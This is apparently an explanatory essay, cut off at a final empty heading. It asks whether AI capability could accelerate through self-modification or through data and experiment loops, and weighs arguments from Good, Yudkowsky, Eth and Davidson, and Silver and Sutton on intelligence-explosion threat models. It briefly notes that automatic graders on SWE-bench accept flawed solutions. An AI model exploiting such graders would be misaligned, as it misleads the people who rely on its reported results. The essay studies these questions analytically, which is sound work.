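# Data, Experiments and Self-Modification as Routes to Accelerating AI Capability

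## Two routes by which AI could speed up its own improvement

Recursive self-improvement occurs when each improvement to an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes that system, or its successor, better at producing the next improvement. It could happen in two main ways. An AI system could redesign its own software. Or it could gather and generate better data to learn from, and run experiments whose results make the next round of learning more productive. AI systems already do some of both, with people choosing the goals. Researchers disagree about which route would speed up AI progress more, and about whether either could speed it up dramatically.

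The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but his guess that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" fits today's leading systems fairly well.

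The phrase "intelligence explosion" has since acquired a more measurable meaning. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives the acceleration while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly fixed. They chose this case because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

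Good describes the step from one machine to the next as an act of design, but leaves out how the designer would find out that the new design was better and what the new machine would have to learn before it was useful. Both are important for systems that learn from data.

### How a model learns

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large collection of simple processing units arranged in layers. Engineers choose its architecture, meaning what the layers are and how they connect, but a learning algorithm sets its weights, the numbers (billions in a large model) that determine how strongly one unit affects another. To train a language model, a program feeds it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this through a vast body of text. The *International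 AI Safety Report 2026* explains that deep learning of this kind replaces hand-written instructions with patterns that the model learns from examples.

A trained model's capability depends on several inputs. Better text gives the model more to learn, and a better architecture or learning algorithm helps it learn more from the same text. An architecture or algorithm that needs little data to reach a given level of skill has high sample efficiency. Compute, the available hardware and processing time, limits how large a model developers can train and how many alternatives they can try first. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so developers don't test every idea at full size.

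Predicting text is only the first stage of training. The same report attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training, which refines a model after that stage, and to extra compute at the time of use. One especially relevant form of post-training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model produces answers to a problem and a program checks them. The learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make output resembling the successful answers more likely. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The model's own attempts serve as synthetic data, which is training data produced by an AI system or a simulation, so nobody has to write out example solutions. The only outside contribution on each attempt is the program's check.

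### Ordinary and recursive improvement

Most improvement in AI has come from people making a model better at a task such as translation or image recognition, with the model playing no part in what they do next. Feedback loops are not new. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design tools, as Chan and colleagues note. They argue that AI might differ from other technologies in how much of the work of producing the next generation it takes over.

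*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a sharper test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about. Neural architecture search fails this test because the search program tries many network layouts and keeps the best, which improves the networks but leaves the program unchanged. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classed this as "weak" recursive self-improvement, which stays within a fixed framework and inevitably runs into diminishing returns. In his "strong" form, the system improves its ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which describes his scheme, found no deployed system that had convincingly reached the strong form. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that nearly all study a similarly limited process called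 bounded refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard.

Coding models make the line harder to draw, because much of building an AI system consists of writing and debugging programs. A model that gets better at coding therefore also gets better at part of the work of making its successor. The AI company Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was merging by May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained largely a human task. Such a company already has a feedback loop, in which its models help its staff build better models.

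### One pass around each loop

Suppose a developer has a coding model and wants its help in making a better one.

In self-modification, an AI system improves by changing its own code, architecture, learning algorithm or weights, or those of its successor. For example, a developer could give a model the program that trains it. The model proposes an edit, perhaps a different rule for adjusting the weights. The developer trains one small network with the old program and another with the edited one, and keeps the edit if it gives a lower error for the same compute. After many such rounds, the developer trains a full-sized successor with the revised program, on the same data as before. The successor is a better programmer, so it takes over the editing.

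Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has built a small working version of the editing stage. *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle* describes how he gave an AI agent a training script and a measure of success. In each attempt, the agent could change the script and then train a model for at most five minutes. If the measure improved, the agent saved the change and built on it in the next attempt. It found 20 improvements to code that Karpathy had considered already well tuned, and he then applied them to a network twice as deep.

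Anthropic runs a similar exercise on each new model it releases, asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold, while a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold on the same task. However, the exercise measures skill at only one stage of the self-improvement loop, because the goal and the measure are fixed in advance and the program trains a small test model rather than the next Claude.

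Now suppose the developer leaves the training program, including its learning algorithm, unchanged and gives the coding model a set of programming problems, each with tests that a correct solution must pass. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a computer runs the tests, and the learning algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that passed. The resulting model has the same architecture but solves problems that the previous one could not. It can then attempt harder problems, and its successful solutions provide training data on things it could not yet do reliably. This is a data loop, a cycle in which a more capable system gathers, generates or selects more informative data, and learning from those data makes it more capable again.

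Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had the model supply the problems as well. A single model both plants bugs in real software and repairs them, and training on both tasks updates the same weights. The reward for planting a bug is highest when some repair attempts succeed but most fail. With the settings they used, a bug that one attempt in ten fixes earns 0.82 points and a bug that half the attempts fix earns 0.1, while a bug that every attempt fixes, or none does, loses 0.8. As the model gets better at repairs, it therefore has to plant harder bugs to keep earning high rewards. The method raised scores on two standard tests of software repair by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points, and it beat an otherwise matched training run that used problems written or curated by people. It still relied on codebases written by programmers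 as its starting material.

Self-modification and data loops both produce new weights, but the system changes different things to get them. In self-modification, it changes the training procedure or edits the weights directly, whereas in a data loop it changes the training data and the procedure stays the same.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, draws nearly the same division by comparing AI improvement to human evolution. It likens code and designs to genes, and reusable products of thought, such as papers, proofs, software tools and training examples, to culture. It adds a third mechanism, division of labour among many AI systems, which can work alongside either. Its clearest example of improvement through data is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning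 from games against itself while its design stayed fixed. Human genes change slowly, so recent gains in human capability have come mostly from culture. AI systems can have their code rewritten in minutes, so the report allows that changes to code and design could matter much more in AI than genetic change has in human history.

### Where the routes run together

The division is useful, but the two routes overlap. Karpathy's agent, for example, edited only code, but it could tell which edits were good only by training a network and checking the result. Very few changes to a learning algorithm come with a proof that they will help, so they have to be tested. If the agent also learned from its record of past trials which kinds of edit tend to work, it would be acquiring research taste (learned judgement about which experiments will be most informative) from data.

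Gains from data also depend on software. Data improve a system only when a learning algorithm uses them to set its weights, and a poor algorithm wastes good data. The procedure that generates the data must be designed too. When Wei and colleagues just asked their model to plant bugs, it tended to make superficial one-line changes from which there was little to learn. Telling it to delete whole pieces of code, or to undo past changes in a project's history, produced better problems and better training. An AI system that came up with those instructions itself would have improved its data by changing its software.

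Researchers' terms can cover both routes and therefore do not show which one produced an improvement. Chan and colleagues count better data, algorithms, code and research processes as "software advances", so a software intelligence explosion in their sense could come from either route or both. Genewein and colleagues concede that code and designs are also data artifacts, though "privileged" ones because they describe the system itself.

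Both loops also need a way to tell better results from worse ones. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement has been strongest where checking is most reliable, as with formal proofs and programs that either run or fail, and that training on a model's own output degrades where answers are hard to check. Code is relatively easy to check, so a coding model's progress is not a reliable guide to progress in law or medicine.

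### Which input sets the pace

Any serious attempt at recursive self-improvement would use both routes, so the practical question is which input would limit progress. Suppose that in a loop like Karpathy's, running on one machine, writing an edit takes one minute and testing it takes five. That allows ten trials an hour. An AI system that wrote edits sixty times faster would raise the figure to just under twelve, and no further gain in writing speed could raise it above twelve. Faster progress would then require more machines or shorter tests, which raise experimental throughput (the number of experiments that can run in a given time), or better choices about which edits to try, which is research taste. Redesign can also ease the limit it runs into, because training code that runs many times faster allows many more trials on the same hardware.

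Delays at full scale are much longer than five minutes. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. They list time-consuming processes among the obstacles to an explosion, along with diminishing returns, tasks that resist automation, and limits on compute and data. Anthropic says progress in large-scale research depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how fast experiments run and how many can run at once. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results. Whether a loop held back in these ways accelerates or fades depends on how quickly its gains outpace its diminishing returns, a question that growth models address.

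Direct measurements are scarce, which Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give as the core reason experts disagree so widely. The first of three positions is that redesign will lead, because AI systems able to do the work of AI researchers will find much better algorithms for roughly the hardware that already exists, including algorithms that learn from far less data. The second is that data and experiments will lead, and that progress could still accelerate sharply, but mainly because more capable systems produce better training data and learn more from each experiment. The third, sceptical position is that dependence on data will prevent an intelligence explosion, because nobody has yet recorded much of what an advanced system would have to learn, and collecting it takes months or years however able the system is.

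Sceptics of this kind can accept that AI will improve itself. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicts that AI progress will accelerate, but that difficulties in gathering data will prolong the process by several years. An intelligence explosion by definition takes months or less, so a delay that long would rule one out.

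## The case that AI will accelerate by redesigning its own software

People have always used their inventions to help them invent more, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI system might be able to redesign its own software. Those who expect this to be the main route to acceleration think the difference makes past technological progress a poor guide to what would follow.

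### Rewriting the part that thinks

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He pointed out that an engineer designing a bridge uses knowledge, such as the theory of gravity, that people gained through methods such as science. Those methods depend on the brain's algorithms, which natural selection produced and nobody can observe by introspection. Yudkowsky called these algorithms the cognitive level, and whatever builds them the metacognitive level.

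In human history, new knowledge and methods have helped people develop further ones. Farming fed more people, some of whom could specialise in inventing, and science made them better at it. But "inventing science is not rewriting your neural circuitry," as Yudkowsky wrote, and the brain's algorithms stayed roughly constant throughout.

If a very capable AI system is asked to write a chess program, writing it leaves the system itself unchanged. But if it is asked to design a better way of storing and retrieving memories, and it uses the old way itself, it can install the new design and improve its performance on every later task, including the next redesign. It has then taken over the work at the metacognitive level, which natural selection did for people and programmers do for AI.

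Yudkowsky compared this with reinvesting interest. If an investor holds a bond paying *m* a year and spends the interest, the total received after *t* years is *y = mt*, which grows in a straight line. If the investor buys more bonds with each payment, the rate of growth depends on the amount already accumulated, so *dy/dt = my* and growth is exponential, *y = e^(mt)*. In general, recursion replaces *y = f(t)* with *dy/dt = f(y)*. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why a trend from before an AI system starts improving itself may not continue afterwards, though he did not think equations this simple could describe such a system.

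A closed loop can also stall. An optimising compiler, which translates code into faster machine instructions, can optimise its own code, but it speeds up only once, by perhaps 50%, and a second pass adds nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought neither was a good enough designer to keep improving itself. He expected any self-improving system either to stall like this or to accelerate very fast, since steady progress in between would require diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength.

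Hanson replied that earlier kinds of growth had also opened new channels for growth, so whether self-redesign counts as new depends on which abstractions one chooses. Yudkowsky answered that one could not predict the effects of the new feedback loop using an abstraction too coarse to include it. That answer is fair but leaves open how much each redesign would add.

He took up that question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), using nuclear fission as an illustration. In the first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore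 depends both on how much each pass returns and on its generation time, the time one full pass takes.

Yudkowsky expected a self-improving system to rewrite its code before it built chip factories, because code changes would produce gains sooner. He noted that if a system can keep reinvesting its gains, a 1.001-fold return in an hour is far better than a 100-fold return in a year. Compounded hourly, that 0.1% gain comes to more than 6,000-fold over the year. He accepted that improvements to code would eventually reach a limit, but thought the system would be far more capable than people by then.

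Yudkowsky's grounds for expecting large returns are less secure. He argued that human minds have obvious flaws (most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads) and that evolution improved brains without visibly diminishing returns. Both arguments suggest that intelligence can improve beyond the human level, but neither shows how quickly an AI system could get there. He himself wrote that nobody understands cognitive algorithms well enough to make precise calculations.

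He also recognised that experiments could slow the loop. Physicists who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for particle accelerators. New instruments take longer to build than new code takes to write, so waiting for them could slow an AI system much as the late neutrons slowed the Chicago reaction.

How much this would matter depends on how many observations a very good reasoner needs. Yudkowsky had already argued in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that it needs very few. In the story, the stars begin flickering in a code aimed at an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The flickers form picture-like grids of about four million bits each, arriving about ten years apart. After four grids, or about two megabytes, physicists have inferred enough about the universe the grids depict to predict the fifth almost exactly. The senders think far more slowly and never realise how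 much the people have learned. Yudkowsky's moral was that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory.

The mathematical limit allows a reasoner to learn a lot from little data. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so twenty ideally informative bits could pick out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. But Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner needs infinite computing power, because it considers every hypothesis that a computer could represent. Even in his story, a whole civilisation spends ten years thinking about each grid. Thinking harder can replace some observations, but it takes compute, which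 is limited when the stock of hardware is fixed.

### Automated researchers on existing hardware

Yudkowsky pictured a program that understands its own code and edits it. Today's models consist mostly of weights that nobody wrote, so in the modern version of the argument, AI does the research that produces the next model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI software research, and ask what would happen if the stock of chips stopped growing.

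Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading model, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Every copy starts with all the skills of the trained model, without the decades it takes to raise and educate a human researcher.

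The first copies of an AI system might be inefficient. If each copy has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would also reduce this thinking time.

If the copies then find a way to run the model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the larger workforce can begin the next project immediately.

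Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show when this loop accelerates. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If improvements become much harder to find and the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, and the one after that lasts four and a half, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The total time then approaches eight months however many doublings there are, so in practice some physical limit would have to end the process. If the number of papers needed doubles each time, the pace stays constant, which corresponds to returns to research effort, or *r*, of exactly 1. Eth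 and Davidson's rough range for *r* on fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2, so progress could either slow down or accelerate.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that software can be improved faster than hardware. Refining an existing model takes much less time than the three months or so needed to train a new one. Putting a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. Software research should also be easier to automate, because AI companies can observe their own staff at work and generate the training data themselves, while much of the skill in chip design passes from master to apprentice at other companies. However, the paper gives the software feedback loop about a 50% chance of accelerating on its own, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

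A larger workforce may also add less than one would expect from the number of copies. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that thousands of similar models will tend to propose similar solutions, and that the judgement of the best few researchers and the time needed for experiments will still limit progress. Yudkowsky also thought more minds would help less than faster or larger ones, and that better-designed minds would help most. The toy model counts only the number of researchers, but Eth and Davidson expect software to make the researchers better as well, and consider such gains much more important than efficiency. Their case is therefore stronger than the toy model if redesign keeps producing better researchers, but weaker if it mainly adds similar ones.

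Experiments are a harder problem because they need the same fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that able researchers would choose better experiments and stop uninformative ones early. They also expect small trials to replace many large ones. OpenAI gave this idea some support when it predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from runs that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But predicting how a known method will behave at larger scale is easier than predicting which of several new methods will work best at that scale.

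Eth and Davidson respond similarly to the objection that training takes months. If research makes training 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to shorten the run and the remaining factor of ten to build a more capable system. A two-month run would then take about 20 days. This works only while efficiency keeps improving and developers are willing to use part of each gain to shorten training. They judge a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware "at least decently likely" but say that nobody can be confident either way.

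### From AI research to the rest of the economy

Like Chan and colleagues, Eth and Davidson count better data as a software improvement, so the acceleration they describe could come from either better data or redesign. Davidson gives redesign the main role in a later essay, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that today's methods would need enormous amounts of data to automate the whole economy, but argues that AI systems will invent a better way to learn before they attempt it.

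The process begins with AI research, which is done almost entirely on computers. A company automating its own research can see where a model fails, write tests for the missing skill and ask its experts for help. Davidson concedes that data shortages might significantly delay this stage. Code is plentiful, but there are few records of how good researchers decide what to try next, and companies might have to build training exercises for most parts of the job.

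Davidson argues that once AI systems can do the research, they no longer need an ever-growing supply of data. Better software gets the same capability from less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset across experiments. He does expect some difficulties with data quality, because AI systems that surpass people will have to make better training material than any person could give them.

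Redesign also creates a problem Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Current models are good at AI research partly because they have learned from millions of human-written explanations and programs that use today's techniques. When an AI system invents a new technique, there are no such examples of it, so the next model may understand it less well than the technique it replaced. The system could write a large and varied set of examples, but that takes time and compute.

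Davidson argues that the tax would slow progress without preventing it from accelerating, because the tax would be roughly the same for each new paradigm. Suppose successive steps would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If the tax makes each step take 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, which still get shorter. This argument depends on the tax staying constant. If the multiplier grew by a third at every step, perhaps because each paradigm was further from anything people had written about, the steps would stop getting shorter. Davidson expects the tax to shrink as AI systems get better at learning from few examples, and would be surprised if all the data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

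He is more worried about scale-dependent improvements, which are changes to a model or training method whose benefit grows with the compute used. If past progress relied on them, holding compute fixed might halve *r*, which he says "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". He classes this as a compute problem rather than a data problem.

If the process continues, its most important product would be a learning algorithm with high sample efficiency. People show that such learning is possible. Transformer gives the example of a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars have needed. Davidson sees several ways for AI to catch up. Researchers could find more efficient training algorithms, or improve a model's ability to learn from material it receives during use, without changing its weights. AI systems could also turn a small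 amount of real data into a larger amount of synthetic data, or search for a new approach. He is unsure that better training algorithms alone would be enough, but expects some combination of these methods to match human sample efficiency. Even an intelligence explosion driven by software redesign might therefore depend partly on AI-generated data.

The new algorithm would still have to work outside AI research. People often doubt that it would, because trained neural networks transfer poorly between tasks. Davidson replies that this confuses a network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train one network for chess and another for Go. The Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, was designed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Similarly, a physicist can't simply start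 work as a doctor, but the learning abilities that let people master physics also let them master medicine.

These examples support his claim that learning algorithms can be general. They are weaker evidence that a general algorithm can also learn from little data. AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed because the rules of chess and Go are easy to simulate, and the Transformer needed large new datasets when researchers applied it to images and sound. Of the examples, only human learning is both general and sample-efficient. Davidson points out that evolution produced it without aiming at modern work, whereas AI companies could aim for transfer and measure it.

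With such an algorithm, AI systems would need about as much experience of a job as a person does, or less. Davidson calculates that 1,000 people in an occupation who recorded their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that an algorithm developed on tidy digital tasks might fail at messy work, where goals are unclear and other people respond in unexpected ways. He doubts that automated researchers in a data centre could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Scores on artificial tests can mislead. For example, Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept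 on SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair.

Davidson proposes testing for transfer directly. Researchers would develop a learning algorithm on one group of digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test how quickly it learned very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems, along with a few tasks in the physical world. If it did poorly, they would revise it and try again. An algorithm that learned all of these from little data would probably not be relying on a peculiarity of code, and Davidson thinks the step from there to ordinary work would be comparatively small.

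The test would be good if researchers held back some tasks until the end. Otherwise, repeated revision could produce an algorithm that suits the chosen tasks and little else, as Reed predicts. Digital tasks, however varied, would also not show whether the algorithm works when feedback is slow and attempts cannot be repeated. A computer can restart a game or an accounting exercise thousands of times and score each attempt immediately, while a manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was right and never get to repeat it. Success on the few slow, real-world tasks in the test would therefore be better evidence for Davidson's claim than success on many more digital ones.

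## The case that data and experiments will drive the acceleration

In Davidson's account, redesign comes first and most of the learning follows. Other researchers expect learning from new data to matter most from the start. They accept that better algorithms help, but think a system's abilities depend mainly on what it has had a chance to learn. Progress could still accelerate, because more capable systems are better at finding things out.

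### Self-improvement when data are scarce

Yudkowsky usually wrote as though algorithms mattered most, and sometimes as though compute did, as when he imagined researchers who run on computers and so think faster whenever the computers improve. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, responded to Yudkowsky's argument by asking what recursive self-improvement would look like if data were the limiting factor. He thought it would look a lot like iterated amplification, in which less intelligent AI systems provide the training signal for more intelligent ones.

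Iterated amplification began as a proposal for training AI systems safely. A person takes a question that one copy of a model would get wrong, splits it into easier parts, gives the parts to several copies and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of the new model help with harder questions.

Longer thinking can serve the same purpose as extra copies. Forethought notes that AI systems could produce better training examples by thinking for longer. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of problems immediately and 70% after an hour's thought. Its longer attempts could teach a successor to solve nearly 70% immediately, and the successor should solve even more with an hour's thought. But the first model still gets 30% wrong after an hour, and unless something catches those errors, the successor learns them too.

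People who replied to Ngo disagreed about whether acquiring better data counts as self-improvement. One compared it to teaching oneself economics. A beginner who has never heard of supply and demand reads a little, learns what to read next, and might eventually publish a paper on auction theory, having become better at choosing from the same library. Another objected that a system changes itself when it installs a better algorithm, but only gains more data when it copies the whole internet and builds machines to run experiments. The objector argued that facts about the world must come from outside the system, but saw a partial exception in data that amount to stored calculation, such as the lessons of many chess games that a program plays against itself.

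The reply to this objection was that the system improves itself when it trains on the data. This is true of neural networks, because training changes their weights. But the improvement is recursive only if what the model learns helps it get better data next time. The self-taught economist meets that condition, but a company that buys a larger collection of web pages does not. Researchers still use the terms differently. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists "scaling models and data" and "recursive self-improvement" as separate pathways to superintelligence, although a data loop has features of both.

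One argument from the same discussion is that data can be the limiting factor even when hardware is plentiful. Many economically valuable tasks are probably easier to learn than the video game StarCraft, yet researchers built strong StarCraft AIs first, because a game provides unlimited practice. Proof checkers and software tests now provide something similar for mathematics and coding, but most jobs have no equivalent.

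### The knowledge production loop

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who writes about AI, describes how such a process could sustain itself. He borrows a distinction from psychology between crystallised intelligence, which draws on existing knowledge, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to think through something new. For an AI system, he defines crystallised intelligence as its performance with very little computation, such as a single pass through its network, and fluid intelligence as the further improvement from using all the thinking time available.

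In his knowledge production loop, a system has new ideas, or takes actions and observes the results, and adds what it learns to its knowledge, which helps it produce better knowledge in the next round. His clearest example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One of its networks suggests promising moves and another estimates who is winning. A search program uses both to look ahead and find better moves than the first network would suggest by itself. AlphaGo plays games against itself in this way, and training on those games improves both networks, so the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaGo's design stays fixed, as AlphaZero's does.

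Every round uses compute, and the rules of Go provide feedback by determining who won each game. Cotton-Barratt thought in early 2025 that language models had a weaker version of the loop, because they lacked such clear feedback and had to search a much wider range of possible ideas.

He distinguishes this loop from one in which AI systems improve their own thinking algorithms. He agrees that the second loop would make an explosion more likely, but he expects that a system might go through many rounds of building on what it had learned before it found a fundamental improvement to its thinking. If so, most of the work leading up to a redesign would be learning.

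Cotton-Barratt also imagines two AI systems. One thinks only slightly better than the language models of 2025 but knows everything civilisation would discover in a few hundred more years at the current pace. The other has an IQ of about 300 but knows only what people knew in the year 600. The first could explain technologies that nobody can build today, while the second would have to rediscover most of science before it could do the same. He finds it quite plausible that the knowledge production loop could transform the world without strongly superhuman thinking. The comparison shows how valuable accumulated knowledge is, but it assumes the first system already has centuries of discoveries, so it can't show how quickly a system with ordinary thinking ability would make them.

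### Three factors in research output

Oliver Sourbut, another AI researcher, thinks the speed of this loop depends on deliberate experimentation. A system learns something from random activity, but it learns far more from the same time and materials if it seeks out what it doesn't yet know. Even the world's fastest and most careful reasoner, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would have to run experiments to discover details that nobody had observed.

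Sourbut divides research output into three factors:

- experimental throughput, or how many experiments researchers run in a given time
- how much general insight they draw from each experiment
- how informative the experiments they choose are.

People sometimes use "sample efficiency" for both insight and choice. Sourbut separates them because interpreting a result well and knowing what to test are different skills.

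Better AI models could raise all three. They can write and run experiments faster than people, which increases throughput. In one small example, Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments, according to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so its 20 improvements came to about one success in 35 trials. An agent that chose experiments twice as well would have needed only 350 trials for the same result. An agent that worked out why the other 680 had failed might have learned from those too. If developers train the next model on the records of these trials, it can start with better judgement about what to try.

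Modest gains in the number of experiments, the share that are informative, and the progress from each informative one multiply together. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month, one in ten is informative, and each informative experiment yields one unit of progress, for a total of 10 units a month. A new model then raises each factor by a fifth, so the laboratory runs 120 experiments, 12% are informative, and each of those yields 1.2 units. Monthly output rises to about 17.3 units, a gain of 73%. If the next model brings the same proportional gains, output reaches almost three times the original 10 units.

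Whether progress accelerates also depends on how much harder each new model is to develop. Suppose the first model takes 12 months, and each later one needs 1.5 times as much progress as the one before. The next two then take about 10.4 and 9 months. If each needs twice as much progress, they take 13.9 and 16.1 months.

Now suppose the laboratory can't run more than 100 experiments a month, perhaps because each one occupies a machine for a fixed time. The other two factors still rise by a fifth with each model, but output grows by only 44%. Even if each model needs 1.5 times as much progress as the last, the development times become 12, 12.5 and 13 months, so the limit on throughput alone turns a slight acceleration into a slight slowdown.

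The example treats the factors as independent, but a laboratory could raise throughput by running smaller experiments that each reveal less. Sourbut expects sharply diminishing returns from adding researchers. Researchers who learn more from each result help more, because they also choose the next experiment better.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI developers will have to rely on data loops to make much further progress. They say that in mathematics, coding and science, AI systems have used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. Human data also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made.

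A fixed method of generating synthetic data would help only for a while, because a system that keeps improving soon outgrows it. The data have to improve along with the system. Silver and Sutton think this will happen if AI agents learn continually from the results of their own actions.

One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated another 100 million by working with a formal proving system.

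Silver and Sutton want agents outside mathematics to learn from results too. When developers train a model on an expert's ratings, the expert usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which are based on what happens after the agent acts. An AI teaching assistant could learn from its students' exam results, and a cooking assistant from whether people liked the cake. Users would still choose the goal, and a neural network could learn which measurements best reflect it.

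Silver and Sutton also argue that thinking alone would leave a system stuck with the assumptions in its training data. A system that had learned to reason from people who lived 300 years ago might have approached a physical problem in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond such ways of thinking by testing hypotheses against the world. This argument is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple. The history of physics supports Silver and Sutton in the case of people, but it doesn't show how many observations a much better reasoner would need.

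Their paper predicts superhuman abilities but not an intelligence explosion. It suggests that the time needed for physical experience "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement, since new drugs would still need lengthy trials. The case for rapid acceleration is therefore strongest for work that a computer can carry out and check.

Silver and Sutton have both since started companies to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's company is valued at $5 billion and aims to build superintelligence using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton founded Oak Lab to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power.

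Sutton now takes a stricter view of which data are useful. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls synthetic data "a big mistake". He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, mean data from generators and simulators that people design, so AlphaProof's work with a proof checker would probably count as experience. They base their objection on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's picture of the world will always be a rough approximation, so the agent must keep correcting it as it meets new situations.

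Javed adds that synthetic data still depend on human experts, who decide which data are worth generating. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, for example, experts would first have to work out what the training data should contain. They would not have to do this if the drone learned from its own flights.

The interviewer pointed out that some newer self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that the companies' engineers must repeatedly correct the simulator when it fails to match real roads. He would instead have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

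Ngo argues that weaker models can produce useful training data for stronger ones, while Sutton and Javed want each agent to learn directly from the world. The experiment by Wei and colleagues gives Javed some support, since their model planted better bugs once people gave it better instructions. But if AI systems learned to write such instructions themselves, they would no longer need the human experts. Sutton's objection would remain, because a simulator designed by an AI system would still leave out most of the world.

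### Does research taste carry over between fields?

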